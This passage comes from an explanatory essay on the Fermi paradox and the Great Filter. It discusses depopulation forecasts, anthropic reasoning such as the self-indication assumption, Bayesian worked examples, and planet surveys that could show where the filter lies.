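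Mullan and Haqq-Misra consider the sustainability solution a compelling possibility because waste heat limits how much energy a civilization can use on its planet. But that limit applies to each planet separately, so a settlement around another star would not warm the home planet. The limit could even give a civilization a reason to spread. The stronger case for slow growth is that long-lived societies might not want more growth, but this would explain a silent sky only if nearly all of them felt that way, including any colonies they had already founded.

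### Too few children

A civilization might also fade away peacefully. The average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady (Dougan 2026, *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*). Dougan extends the trend to 1.35 births and calculates that the world's population would peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, then fall to ten million around 2549 and 10,000 around 3002. If fertility fell to 0.6 instead, the population would drop to 10,000 by 2434.

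Dougan expects the same decline in fertility wherever a species has no predators, saves most of its infants, can control reproduction and lives well enough to prefer other activities. It would not take a war, an accident or a wicked ruler. Low fertility already affects very different cultures on Earth, so there is better evidence of a common pattern for this explanation than for most forms of self-destruction.

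The forecast still extrapolates about 60 years of data over almost 1,000 years. It also treats humanity as one population with one birth rate. Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that groups with slightly higher growth can dominate a population within a few generations. Suppose ten million people belong to communities that grow by 1% a year while everyone else dwindles. After 500 years, those communities would have more than 1.4 billion members if their descendants kept the same habits. Many descendants might not, but extinction requires every such community to change on every inhabited planet.

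Machines could also continue without people. Dougan argues that they will remain tools and stop working when their users die out, and that conscious machines would already have colonized the galaxy. This argument is circular, because he uses the silence to support an assumption he needs to explain it. Machines also would not need to be conscious to copy themselves, since bacteria reproduce without consciousness.

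### Observations that could separate the explanations

All the explanations predict a quiet sky, so only evidence of other kinds can separate them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Life is rare | Many suitable planets with no sign of life | Life that began independently on several planets |
| Self-destruction | Several planets with abandoned or ruined technology | Many old civilizations still active |
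| Technology we cannot detect | Unexplained waste heat without radio signals | Advanced civilizations that keep using ordinary radio |
| Slow growth | Old civilizations with few settlements | A widely settled galaxy |
| Burnout or stability | Very short and very long lives, with few in between | Fast growth that lasts for many thousands of years |
| Depopulation | Undamaged technology whose builders gradually disappeared | Advanced populations that remain steady or grow |

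Astronomers can start with the first row by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that oxygen together with methane would be a promising sign of life. Astronomers could not tell from these gases whether anything intelligent lived there, and a planet might look much the same after a civilization had collapsed. Finding life on many planets would make it unlikely that the sky is silent because life rarely begins, but intelligence could still be rare.

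Ruins would be more direct evidence, if they lasted. The refrigerant CFC-12 stays in the air for only about 100 years. At Garrett's rate of one new civilization per century, only about one planet in the galaxy would show such pollution from a dead civilization at any time. Satellites in high orbits can remain for millions of years, so 10,000 planets might have abandoned ones, but a belt of satellites as sparse as Earth's would be invisible from another star.

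Haqq-Misra and Baum favour searching the Solar System for probes, because finding one would be nearly conclusive evidence of alien technology. A probe that still exchanged messages with its makers would show that at least one civilization had survived. A probe that no longer worked would be harder to interpret, since its makers might have destroyed themselves, died out slowly or lost interest.

The first civilization astronomers find may also not be typical. Wong and Bartlett expect those near burnout to be the easiest to detect, because they change their planets fastest and waste the most energy. Garrett expects searches to favour civilizations whose technology changes slowly, because they stay detectable for longer. A single discovery could therefore mislead us about how civilizations usually end. Estimating how many destroy themselves would require finding several, at different ages.

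## What the silence says about humanity's own chances

We can judge humanity's chances from the silence and from direct evidence such as arsenals, false alarms and treaties, which doesn't depend on astronomy. The silence adds to this evidence only if it changes the probability of a late filter, meaning something that stops most civilizations after they reach our level of technology.

### Why Bostrom hopes Mars is dead

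In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hoped that space probes would find Mars completely sterile. If life had begun independently on Mars, it would have started twice around one star, so its origin could hardly be the improbable step. The Great Filter would then be more likely to lie ahead of us. If it does, almost every civilization at our stage fails, and we have no reason to expect better luck.

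More complex life would be worse news. Bacteria on Mars would still allow for a filter at the origin of complex cells, but a vertebrate fossil would rule out nearly every biological step as the filter. The life would also have to be unrelated to ours, because impacts have thrown Martian rocks to Earth and microbes might have travelled inside one.

Bostrom looked for an early filter among steps that happened only once on Earth and took a very long time. Complex cells fit well, since they appeared about 1.8 billion years after simple ones and apparently only once. But *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether any such step was really improbable. A step may have come late, for example, because the environment had to change first. The paper doesn't claim to refute the older view, but if it is right, there are fewer candidates for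 an early filter and the silence is more worrying.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were two early filters. The molecules that read the genetic code are built from instructions written in that code, so the code and its reader had to develop together. They see a similar difficulty in the origin of language. This is a conjecture, but if language is the filter, even a fossil vertebrate on Mars would be no cause for alarm, because humanity has already passed that filter.

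### A worked example

Suppose we start with equal probabilities for an early filter, a late filter and no filter, and split the early filter's share equally between the origin of life and later steps in evolution. Silence is certain with either filter, but has only a 1% chance with no filter. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of silence in that case, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

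For the last column of the table, suppose a probe finds microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth. The chance of this is 10% if life begins easily and one in a million if the origin of life is the filter.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After the silence | After finding microbes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter, at the origin of life | 16.7% | 24.9% | Under 0.001% |
| Early filter, at a later step | 16.7% | 24.9% | 33.1% |
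| Late filter | 33.3% | 49.8% | 66.2% |
| No filter | 33.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The silence raises the probability of a late filter from 33% to about 50%, the same as for an early filter. The increase comes entirely from nearly eliminating the third possibility, and the silence is not evidence for a late filter over an early one. If we had started with 90% for an early filter and 5% for each of the others, the probability of a late filter would have risen only to 5.3%. This is why Sandberg and colleagues, who think life may well be extremely rare, consider the silence very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* makes the same point.

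Finding the microbes does make a late filter twice as likely as an early one. The size of the shift depends on how much of the early filter's probability we had assigned to the origin of life. If it had been nine-tenths instead of half, the probability of a late filter would rise to 90%.

To turn these into probabilities that humanity will fail to expand, which includes deciding to stay at home, suppose that a late filter makes failure practically certain and that, from direct evidence, we put the chance of failure without one at 20%. The total chance of failure is then 47% at the start, 60% after accounting for the silence and 73% after accounting for the microbes. Humanity would face the 20% risk even if it were alone in the universe.

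### When alien life would be good news

Verendel and Häggström (2017), in *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*, tested Bostrom's argument with three unknown probabilities:

- r, that a suitable planet develops simple life
- s, that simple life leads to a civilization like ours
- q, that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe

If there are N suitable planets, the chance of complete silence is (1 − rsq)^N. With N around 10²², at least one of r, s and q must be tiny. Verendel and Häggström then asked how finding simple life on one planet would change the expected value of q.

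They first treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each probability. Under that assumption, finding life lowered the expected q, as Bostrom had argued. But the assumption gives almost no weight to very small values, and the probability of life arising could be very small if it needed one particular long molecule to form by chance. So they also treated every power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as equally likely, and finding life again lowered the expected q.

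Setting r, s and q equal reversed the result. In that case, complex things are either generally likely or generally unlikely to arise in a universe, and finding life is evidence that they are likely. With 10²² planets, the expected q would rise about 120-fold, but only from about one in five billion to one in 43 million.

Verendel and Häggström think it is too extreme to assume the three probabilities are exactly equal, and they still find Bostrom's conclusion somewhat appealing. But the reversal persists even if the three can differ by any amount, as long as the chance that they differ at all is small enough. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the early and late steps being largely independent. This assumption is reasonable, since self-destruction probably has little to do with the chemistry of the first cells, but nobody has tested it.

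### Grace's argument from our own existence

So far we have treated our own existence as no evidence about how often civilizations arise, because every observer lives on a planet where one did. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is evidence, and it favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads. If all you know is that you are one of the people created, then under SIA heads is twice as likely as tails.

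Katja Grace applied this rule to the Great Filter in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* (2010). She imagined three equally likely worlds, each with three planets, one of which reaches the last stage.

| Position of the filter | Planets that reach an early stage | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early stage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the early stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
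| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

We know that we are at the middle stage. The three possible worlds have one, one and three planets at that stage, so SIA weights them 1:1:3, and the probability of a late filter rises from 33% to 60%. With a million planets instead of three, the weights would be 1:1:1,000,000, and a late filter would be practically certain. In *Very Bad News*, Hanson responded to this argument by drastically raising his estimate of the risk to humanity, and he called for better refuges.

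SIA is contentious. Many people think heads and tails remain equally likely in the coin example. Bostrom has objected that a philosopher who accepted SIA could settle a dispute between two theories of physics by choosing the one that predicts more people, without any experiment.

The main rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). It treats you as a random member of the observers in whichever world is real, and gives no extra weight to worlds with more observers. Its result for Grace's three worlds depends on who counts as an observer:

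- If only people at our stage count, the late filter stays at 33%.
- If expanding civilizations also count, and each has as many people as a civilization like ours, it rises to 43%.
- If each expanding civilization has 1,000 times as many people, it rises to 60%, the same as under SIA.

If most people lived in expanding civilizations, we would be surprisingly unusual, so the self-sampling assumption (SSA) favours the world where more people live at our stage. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* compares this reasoning to the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that there may not be many more people to come. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), examined three principles of anthropic reasoning, including SSA, at most one of which can be correct. The other two always raised the estimated risk of extinction, while the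 effect of SSA depended on the numbers used.

Other critics accept SIA but not Grace's conclusion. *SIA won't doom you* objects that her example leaves out time, although we know roughly how old the galaxy is. An empty sky would not surprise a civilization that arose when the galaxy was young. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that if some civilizations get past the filter and run enormous numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours, SIA favours that world over one where every civilization fails. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt SIA itself.

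### A test involving spacecraft

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, take time into account and still get a pessimistic result from SIA. In their model, civilizations like ours appear at random at a rate γ. A fraction q of them go on to expand from galaxy to galaxy at a speed v, measured as a share of the speed of light. The number of civilizations like ours that find themselves in empty space today is proportional to

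γ e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the share of space that nobody has yet occupied. Olson and Ord treat every power of ten in a very wide range of γ as equally likely. Adding up all these possibilities multiplies our starting probability for each pair of q and v by

1/(qv³)

SIA therefore favours a low q, because a universe where few civilizations expand has more room for young ones. If we first thought that q was equally likely to be 50% or 1%, we should now be 98% confident that it is 1%. If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of then deciding to expand, the same calculation lowers our estimates of both, so we cannot assume that the other civilizations simply chose to stay at home.

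An empty survey of the sky would not change this outlook. In the model, a low q goes with a high γ, which gives the same expected number of expanding civilizations as a high q with a low γ, so counting them can't distinguish the two cases. The estimate of q would return to its original value only once humanity began its own expansion, after it had already survived the danger.

The highest practical speed of spacecraft provides an earlier test. If we first thought it was equally likely to be 10% or 90% of light speed, SIA would make the slower speed 729 times as likely. Olson and Ord therefore predict that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny craft to a nearby star at 20% of light speed, will run into frustrating difficulties. If much higher speeds proved practical, that would discredit both this prediction and the pessimism about survival. Slow progress would be weaker evidence in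 favour of them, since fast spacecraft are hard to build anyway. A complete survey that found nobody would cancel the prediction about speed, but not the one about survival.

### Loud and quiet civilizations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start by asking why humanity appeared so early. If a planet must pass n improbable steps to produce a civilization, the chance of passing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will shine far longer than the Sun, so unless their planets are unsuitable, most civilizations should appear long after ours.

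Hanson and colleagues explain why we are early by the spread of "loud" civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. No new civilization like ours can arise in that space, so ours had to appear before it was filled. They estimate the model's three quantities from Earth's history, today's date and the absence of loud civilizations in our sky. They conclude that loud civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. In their model, we don't see these civilizations because they expand at close to the speed of light and so arrive soon after their light does. Their conclusion is the opposite of what Olson and Ord expect, because Hanson and colleagues do not use SIA.

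A civilization is "quiet" if it fails to expand, fails to last or leaves no visible mark. Suppose a quiet civilization lasts a million years on average and has a chance p of becoming loud. If p is low, there are many quiet civilizations for every loud one.

| To expect at least one other quiet civilization | p must be below about |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere that we could now see | 1 in 1,000 |
| In our galaxy at any time in the past | 1 in 10,000 |
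| In our galaxy today | 1 in 10 million |

A radio signal from a living civilization in our galaxy would therefore be a bad sign for us, since p presumably applies to us too. If p were 1%, we would expect only about 0.01 other civilizations in the galaxy's whole history. There would probably have been no others to destroy themselves, so rarity would explain the silence. The model does not predict p, and a low p could also mean that most civilizations prefer to stay small.

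Much depends on the improbable steps, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that criticism of the hard-steps model has blunted the impact of this work. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes a tension with the principle that our part of the universe should be typical, because we would have to live in one of the regions that nobody has reached. It adds that surveys of distant galaxies could test the idea. Ivliev objects that expansion need not be visible. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility, and predict that if the changes are subtle and the expansion is slower, astronomers could find many long circular arcs in the sky at the borders of occupied regions.

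### What a survey of planets could settle

Telescopes could narrow down the position of the filter by measuring how common life and technology are. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, calculate how many planets this would take. To detect a feature that a fraction η of planets have, with confidence c, astronomers must examine about

N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − η)

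If astronomers examined 60 habitable planets and found no life, they could be 95% confident that no more than 5% of such planets have it. If all 60 had life but none had technology, they could be equally confident that no more than 5% of planets with life have technology. But if only three had life and none had technology, that limit would rise to 64%.

| Life | Technology on living planets | Planets to examine | Suggested position of the filter |
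|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | About 50 | Behind us, or there is none |
| Common | Rare | About 100 | Close to us, just behind or just ahead |
| Rare | Common | About 300 | Behind us, at the origin of life |
| Rare | Rare | About 3,000 | Behind us, though another could lie ahead |

In the first row, common technology would be good news for survival, since many civilizations would have lasted long enough for us to see them. But if none had spread between the stars, something would still be stopping expansion, which is a late filter by Hanson's definition. Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility for the third row, that interstellar travel is impossible.

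The second row is the most worrying, but a survey of 100 planets could not distinguish self-destruction from technology rarely arising. If every living planet eventually had a civilization that stayed visible for 5,000 years out of five billion, the chance of detecting even one among 100 planets would be 0.01%. Even if each stayed visible for 100 million years, the survey would miss them all about 13% of the time.

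The bad news may also come first. Haqq-Misra and colleagues based their figure of 60 planets on LUVOIR, a proposed space telescope with a mirror up to 15 metres across. It would have looked for gases such as oxygen and methane, but was poorly suited to the mid-infrared light in which many industrial gases are easiest to detect. NASA now plans a smaller telescope, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, which is meant to examine about 25 potentially habitable planets. If it found no life on any of them, the upper limit would be 11%.

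### Claims of life so far

Nobody has confirmed life beyond Earth. In April 2025 a team led by the Cambridge astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan reported signs of dimethyl sulfide in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b. On Earth, this gas comes mainly from marine microbes. Other teams analysed the same data and found no convincing signal. Scientists have also detected the gas in a comet, so it can form without life.

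In September 2025, scientists working with NASA's Perseverance rover described a Martian rock with small spots of iron minerals that microbes often produce on Earth. Chemical reactions without life might also have made the spots, and the sample is still on Mars. If microbes did make them, scientists would still need to show that those microbes were unrelated to life on Earth. Any life on the planet K2-18b, about 124 light-years away, would almost certainly have begun independently.

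Neither claim should change our estimates much yet. In the worked example, someone who thought a report of independent life had a 10% chance of being right would raise their probability of a late filter from about 50% to about 51%.
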